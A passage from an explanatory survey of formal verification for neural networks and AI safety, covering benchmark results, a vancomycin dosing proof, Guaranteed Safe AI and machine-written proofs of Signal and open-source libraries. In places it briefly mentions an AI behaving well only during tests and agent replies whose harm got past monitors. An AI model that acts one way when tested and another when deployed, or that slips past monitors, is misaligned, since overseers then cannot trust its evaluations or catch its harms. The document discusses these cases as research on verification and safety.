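| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 6 s | 412 | 135 | No proof |
| Same robot, training for robustness | 4 | 6 s | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
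| Drone with four rotors | 12 | 5 s | 33 | 3,466 | Unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | Unknown | No result | Unknown |

The number of state variables doesn't predict the difficulty very well. CORA verified the drone, which has twelve, in half a minute, while the spacecraft has only four and remains unsolved. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the spacecraft's difficulty to its safety rule, which limits the speed according to the distance and is the only nonlinear rule in the set. For the drone, CROWN-Reach split the starting region into 1,024 pieces, and JuliaReach could prove the property only for a starting region a hundred times narrower in each direction.

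Training again made a large difference, as CORA proved the obstacle task about 180 times faster for the robot trained on whole sets of states instead of single points.

The starting regions are small. In the car-following problem, each car's starting speed may vary by only 0.2 m/s, and the proof covers a single braking event. The controllers have at most about a thousand neurons. The tools proved and refuted essentially the same problems as in 2025, though JuliaReach became several times faster on some of them.

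The result also depends on how the controller's timing is modeled. The fourth tool, immrax, models the controller as reacting continuously, while in the competition's version it reacts at fixed intervals. The controller for a single pendulum passes when it reacts at fixed intervals and fails when it reacts continuously. Both results are correct because they are about different systems.

### Vancomycert

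*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) applies the whole method to dosing vancomycin, an antibiotic for severe infections. Too much of the drug damages the kidneys, and too little fails to cure the patient. The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 neurons, to choose a dose every 12 hours from the drug's concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The safety goal is that the concentration never exceeds a fixed limit, however long the treatment lasts.

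The condition that joins the two proofs is that the current concentration plus the largest rise the new dose can cause must not exceed the limit. In the model of the body that the proofs use, this rise is the dose multiplied by a constant that depends on the patient. For example, if the limit is 20 and every 100 milligrams adds at most 1 to the concentration, the network may give up to 500 milligrams at a reading of 15.

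This condition is linear, so a network verifier can check it. Marabou proved it for every permitted combination of the five inputs, including ages from 18 to 89 and weights from 50 to 100 kilograms.

The proof assistant Rocq handles everything that involves time, using induction on the number of doses. When a new dose is due, the effect of every earlier dose has already peaked, so the old total can only fall. That total was at most the limit, and the condition ensures that the new dose doesn't push it over, so the limit holds after any number of doses. Marabou couldn't have proved this, because it examines one run of the network at a time. The Rocq proof doesn't use the network's weights.

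The weak point is the link between Marabou and Rocq. Vehicle, the specification language that connects them, passes Marabou's result to Rocq as an axiom, a statement that Rocq accepts without proof. If Marabou has a bug or Vehicle mistranslates the property, Rocq will still accept the final theorem. Sirman and colleagues acknowledge this and hope that Vehicle will eventually produce full proof certificates for Rocq to check. Proof-producing versions of Marabou already exist, so this gap looks fixable.

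The verified condition also differs slightly from the one the theorem needs. Marabou could not handle the exact inequality, so Sirman and colleagues split the condition in two. While the concentration is below 99 percent of the limit, the predicted peak must stay strictly under the limit. In the last 1 percent, the dose must be smaller than a tiny threshold, and the argument treats any dose that small as zero. Whatever delivers the drug must do the same. Any overshoot from such doses would be minute, but the theorem doesn't allow for one.

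The theorem also defines the total concentration as the sum of the doses the controller has given, which leaves out any drug already in the patient's blood at the start. The same induction would probably cover that case, since the leftover drug only declines, but the stated theorem doesn't.

The proof's largest assumption is its model of the body, which treats the body as a single container and assumes that the patient swallows the drug. For severe infections, hospitals normally give vancomycin into a vein because the gut absorbs very little of it. Sirman and colleagues chose the simple model to keep the proof manageable and acknowledge that more accurate ones exist.

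The theorem also covers only overdoses. A network that gave almost no drug would satisfy it, even though the patient might die of the infection. Sirman and colleagues didn't evaluate how well their network treats patients, since their aim was to show that the proof method works.

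## Properties that are hard to write down, and proposals to supply them

Sirman and colleagues could specify an overdose limit because it is a single number, but a cure depends on much that their model leaves out. Faster computers can verify a network in less time, but they don't help people who can't state precisely what the network should do.

A first attempt at specifying a car's stop-sign recognition network might require it to answer "stop sign" whenever the picture contains a red octagon with the word STOP on it. Someone would then have to define "red octagon" in terms of pixel values, in a way that works at dusk, from the side, and when a branch covers two of the corners. Even then the rule would be wrong, because Japan's stop signs are triangles and a car shouldn't stop for an octagon on a T-shirt.

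Harm is harder still to define, because it depends on facts outside the text. The same paragraph about the lethal dose of a sedative can help a nurse or a poisoner. A formula based only on the answer must treat the two cases alike, so it gets at least one of them wrong. A formula could also take into account who is asking, but usually the only evidence of that is what the asker says.

### Stand-ins for a definition

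Nobody has formulas for these properties, so researchers verify a substitute they hope is close enough. They usually check that the network's classification stays the same within a perturbation ball, the set of inputs within a small distance of a given input. But a photograph of a road sign in fog is far outside the ball around a clear photograph of the same sign.

To get closer to fog, Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, use a generator, a second network that learns from examples how pictures change. It takes a clean picture x and a short list of numbers z, and outputs a changed picture G(x, z). Different values of z might give light or heavy fog. The specification is then

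for all z in a given range, the classifier gives G(x, z) the same label as x

The verifier treats the generator and the classifier as one long network. Only the few numbers in z vary, so the verifier can split their ranges, which would be infeasible for pixels. A 2023 benchmark for such shifts, whose generator slants handwritten digits sideways, was still included in the 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues report on.

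A proof of this kind covers every image the generator can produce. Whether those include all the foggy images a car will encounter is an empirical question, and the answer depends on the generator's training examples.

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, put a network inside the specification itself. To express "the car stops at stop signs", they let a second network decide what counts as a stop sign. The verifier then tries to prove that, for every picture,

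if the sign detector answers "stop sign", the driving network brakes

The competition's old specification format could not express properties that involve several networks, or several runs of one. Ladner and colleagues say the 2026 version can. But if a rule relies on a second network to recognize stop signs, proving it establishes only that the two networks agree. If both learned from similar photographs, both may miss a stop sign covered in stickers. The rule's "if" condition is then false, so the rule is satisfied even though the car doesn't stop.

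### Boxes around sentences

Text has no equivalent of a one-step change in brightness, because changing a single word can reverse a sentence's meaning. Verifiers therefore work on embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent sentences, usually with similar meanings close together. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) describes this approach, which led to the competition's sentence benchmark, safeNLP. Each safeNLP specification covers the smallest box around a group of rewordings, with each sentence represented by 30 numbers.

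The box can leave out most of the sentences it is supposed to cover. Suppose the rewordings are random draws from all the ways people phrase a question, and the 30 numbers vary independently. With 20 rewordings, a new one has a 19/21 chance, or about 90 percent, of falling between the lowest and highest earlier values of any one number. To land in the box it must do so for all 30 numbers, which has a chance of (19/21)^30, or about 5 percent. With 100 rewordings, the chance is about 55 percent. Real sentences don't match these assumptions exactly, but a box that contains every example used to build it may still miss the next customer's wording.

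The box can also include sentences with a different meaning. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with "Are you a robot?" at (1, 5) and "Am I talking to a machine?" at (5, 1). The smallest box around them includes the point (5, 5), where "Do you sell robots?" might be. A good classifier answers that question differently, so the specification is wrong and the verifier reports a violation even though the network is right. Most points in the box match no sentence, so a counterexample may also be something nobody could type.

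Some of safeNLP's 662 violations may therefore be due to flaws in the boxes, and the 418 proofs may cover few sentences beyond the ones that defined the boxes. Casadio and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the mismatch between a region's geometry and the meaning of the sentences in it. They found that tiny regions around single sentences are easy to verify but contain hardly any other sentences, while regions shaped by real rewordings contain more and are harder to verify. They recommend reporting both the share of regions proved and how many unseen rewordings fall inside a region.

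### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a framework in which the requirement concerns the world instead of pictures or text. It has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a certificate, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in that world model.

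The braking shield from the previous section fits this description. Its world model contains a car, a gap and brakes of known strength. Its specification is that the gap never falls below zero, and its verifier is KeYmaera X. In this model a stop sign is an object with a position, so "the car stops before the sign" can be written in one line of algebra.

The difficulty then moves to perception, because the car detects the sign only through its camera. A complete proof needs either a model of every image a sign can produce or an assumption that the camera system finds the sign.

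Dalrymple and colleagues, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, are concerned with systems far more capable than a car's speed controller. They don't expect people to write the necessary world models unaided, so they suggest that AI systems help and that people audit the result. Their scale for world models runs from having none, through learned simulators, to models that experts have fully audited and models proved consistent with physics. The guarantee can also be a limit on the probability of harm, instead of a promise that harm never happens.

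Tegmark and Omohundro, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper, made a more sweeping case in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). Testing can't establish that a system smarter than its testers is safe, because it might behave well only during the tests. A proof avoids this problem, since no amount of intelligence makes a false theorem true. People don't need to understand how an AI found a proof, because a small checker can confirm it. Verifying a giant network directly is computationally infeasible in general, so Tegmark and Omohundro want AI to extract what the network has learned into ordinary code, prove that code correct, and run it on hardware that accepts only programs with valid proofs. They call this the only path to AGI (AI with human-level abilities across the board) that people can be sure of controlling.

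However intelligent a system is, it cannot make a proven theorem false, but it can cause harm that the theorem leaves out. A very capable system is also more likely than a weak one to find an action that its designers forgot to forbid, so the specification matters more as AI improves.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to build such systems is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme directed by Dalrymple that Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched in 2024. In the original plan, people and AI systems would together write a world model and a specification for a particular job, such as balancing an electricity grid. An AI system would then propose a solution with a proof, and a "gatekeeper" would let the solution run only if the proof passed checking. The programme was to have three strands, which would develop the mathematical language and tools,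 the AI that uses them, and the applications.

By 2026 the emphasis had moved from building specialised AI to the tools, because general-purpose models were improving so quickly at mathematics and code that a separate system made less sense. A grid, one of the chosen applications, avoids much of what makes the general problem hard because it has known equations, measurable quantities and a fairly clear idea of failure.

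### Objections and replies

Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs won't give strong guarantees about the AI threats people worry about most, partly because models of the physical world are incomplete. A model of a computer chip can be nearly exact because engineers build the chip to follow a written list of instructions. No such list exists for a human body, so the vancomycin proof treats the patient as a single container.

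Defenders can answer that a model only has to be cautious, as in the car proof by Prebet and colleagues, which allows for a range of braking strengths. Software can also compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a safe fallback when they diverge. Both answers work well for a car but less well for a new molecule. The range of its possible effects on the body would be so wide that the system could approve nothing, and the divergence may show up only after someone has swallowed it.

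Dickson also points out that inputs cannot be trusted, because a proof starts from measurements that can be wrong or forged. The vancomycin network might receive a correct concentration from another patient's blood sample, and every step of the proof would still be valid. Digital signatures and tamper-resistant sensors fit well with Tegmark and Omohundro's plans for hardware. They can show which device sent a reading and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the nurse labelled the right tube.

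The remaining objection is that important harms are hard to define. For example, proving that a DNA synthesis machine never produces anything dangerous would require a formula that separates dangerous sequences from harmless ones, including sequences that have never existed. It is much easier to prove that the machine refuses any order that matches a list of known pathogens, and that no order bypasses the check. This narrower theorem is useful because it rules out the easy routes, but it doesn't cover newly designed pathogens that aren't on the list.

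That exchange is typical. Proponents can usually state a useful property, but it usually leaves out some harm that critics can name. Dickson seems right that nobody is close to a specification for "causes no serious harm". The framework can still be useful, because Dalrymple and colleagues ask only for guarantees relative to a stated model, and a grid operator or a car maker can do a lot with those.

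### When proofs become cheap

For decades, proofs about software took so much labour that few developers got far enough to worry about the quality of their specifications. AI has quickly reduced that labour. CompCert, a C compiler whose developers proved that it translates programs correctly, originally took six years. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that coding agents working in parallel moved it to Lean in six weeks. Moving a project is easier than creating one, partly because the statement to prove already exists.

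In mathematics, stating a theorem is often easier than proving it. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Anthropic's Claude runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, too many for anyone to read. But the hypothesis itself fits in a sentence, and mathematicians have agreed on its meaning since the nineteenth century, so there was little left to dispute once Lean's small checking program had accepted the proof. Software is harder to specify. Metz, reporting for the New York Times on companies that want to verify the world's programs, notes that someone must first define how each application should behave, and that designers can't foresee everything that will go wrong in use.

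One way around this is to choose a property that applies to every program. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program many random inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned these tests into specifications, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, and then wrote proofs for Rocq to check. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

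The theorems cover 239 entry points, the places where a test feeds data into a library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), under the theorems the program exits normally for any input under 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check, in a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Testing could not try all those inputs. One of the bugs found, in an image decoder, needed an input of about 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory to trigger.

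This result is very large, but the specification is so modest that a library could satisfy it while reading every date as 1 January 1970, as long as it never crashed.

### AlphaProof Code and Signal

A messaging app's security is a more demanding property to write down. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its system AlphaProof Code had verified core cryptographic protections in Signal, whose protocol WhatsApp and Google Messages also use. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, report that the proof extends to individual machine instructions. It therefore also covers mistakes programmers make when implementing a sound design, which design-level proofs miss.

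The work took four weeks. People and several AI models together translated Signal's security goals into formal statements, and human experts reviewed every one, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026). Agents built on Google's Gemini then wrote the proofs. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* counts 1.2 million lines of Lean for the reasoning about the protocol and 5.3 million to connect it to the compiled program. The agents also audited the code and marked 1 percent of it for people to check. (Kohli and Chaudhuri's own summary gives the total only as "over three million" lines.)

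According to the theorems, outsiders can't read or forge messages, and an attacker who briefly obtains a device's keys learns only part of the conversation. Signal constantly changes its keys so that a stolen key can't decrypt earlier messages, and it keeps adding new secrets so that later messages become safe again.

The proof does not cover the whole Signal app. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the verified program is a small harness for one-to-one conversations, built from part of Signal's library. Libnanews' *Signal* adds that the proof assumes the basic encryption routines behave as described. The theorem would still be true if an app contained extra code that copied messages elsewhere. The team had a head start, because Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and the organisation behind Lean had launched a verification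 project called Signal Shot that April, and earlier work had covered smaller pieces of the code. Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026) reports that Google declined to say what the work cost.

The researchers found no new vulnerabilities. To check that this result was meaningful, they put two long-fixed bugs back into a copy of the code, and in both cases AlphaProof Code produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure. Such a proof is much better evidence than a failed attempt to prove the code secure, which might only mean that the agents gave up. The check mainly tests the specifications, because one with an accidental gap, like the blank field in Moon and Varshney's experiment, could have let the buggy versions pass. However, two bugs are a small sample, and both were already known.

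Tom's Hardware quotes the researchers' main lesson: "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". The researchers spent most of their effort on specifications.

### Checking the statement

Libnanews reports that the specifications and machine description, which a reader has to trust, total about 26,000 lines. That is 0.4 percent of the length of the proofs, so a reviewer has far less to read, but it is still roughly 500 printed pages of dense formal definitions. A mistake in any of them could undermine the result without triggering an error in Lean.

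Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, argues that the weak point of the whole field is now checking that a theorem states the right property. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both proved facts about the compiled program, which removes the compiler from the trusted base but adds a model of the processor and of Linux. When a proof took years, its developers' reputations depended on the theorem being worth proving, and other researchers reviewed the work and built on it. Agents can now produce proofs far faster than experts can review the theorem statements. Keles wants people to name the properties they have proved instead of calling software "formally verified".

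One proposal is to let AI write the specifications too. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), whose company sells verification services, discuss an Anthropic engineer who asked Claude to formalise one of Anthropic's code libraries and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They accept that the bugs were real but point out that such a run doesn't establish that the code is correct, because a proof covers only the model of the code and the specification that a person or an AI chose.

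Some safeguards against bad statements work automatically. As with Philipp's locked specifications, the prover in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) can't change the theorem, and a separate program rejects any proof that has gaps or uses unapproved axioms. Other provers try to prove the negation of any statement they can't prove. If they succeed, there is an error in the code or the specification. These checks don't catch a true statement that leaves out something important. Putting old bugs back into the code can reveal such omissions, but only for kinds of failure that someone has already seen.

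Proofs that take little effort to produce will probably help most with the ordinary software around a model. Moon and Varshney verified a tiny agent framework with four types of action, and the Signal result suggests that agents could do the same for a full-sized one, down to its machine code. A rule that refunds never exceed the price paid is short enough for a shop's manager to review. Keles compares software to a car. Engineers can specify what the engine must do, but no formula defines a good seat, which has to suit the people who sit in it. The harm that got past the monitors in the LeanGuard and FORGE tests was in the agents' replies, which, like the seat, are hard to specify.
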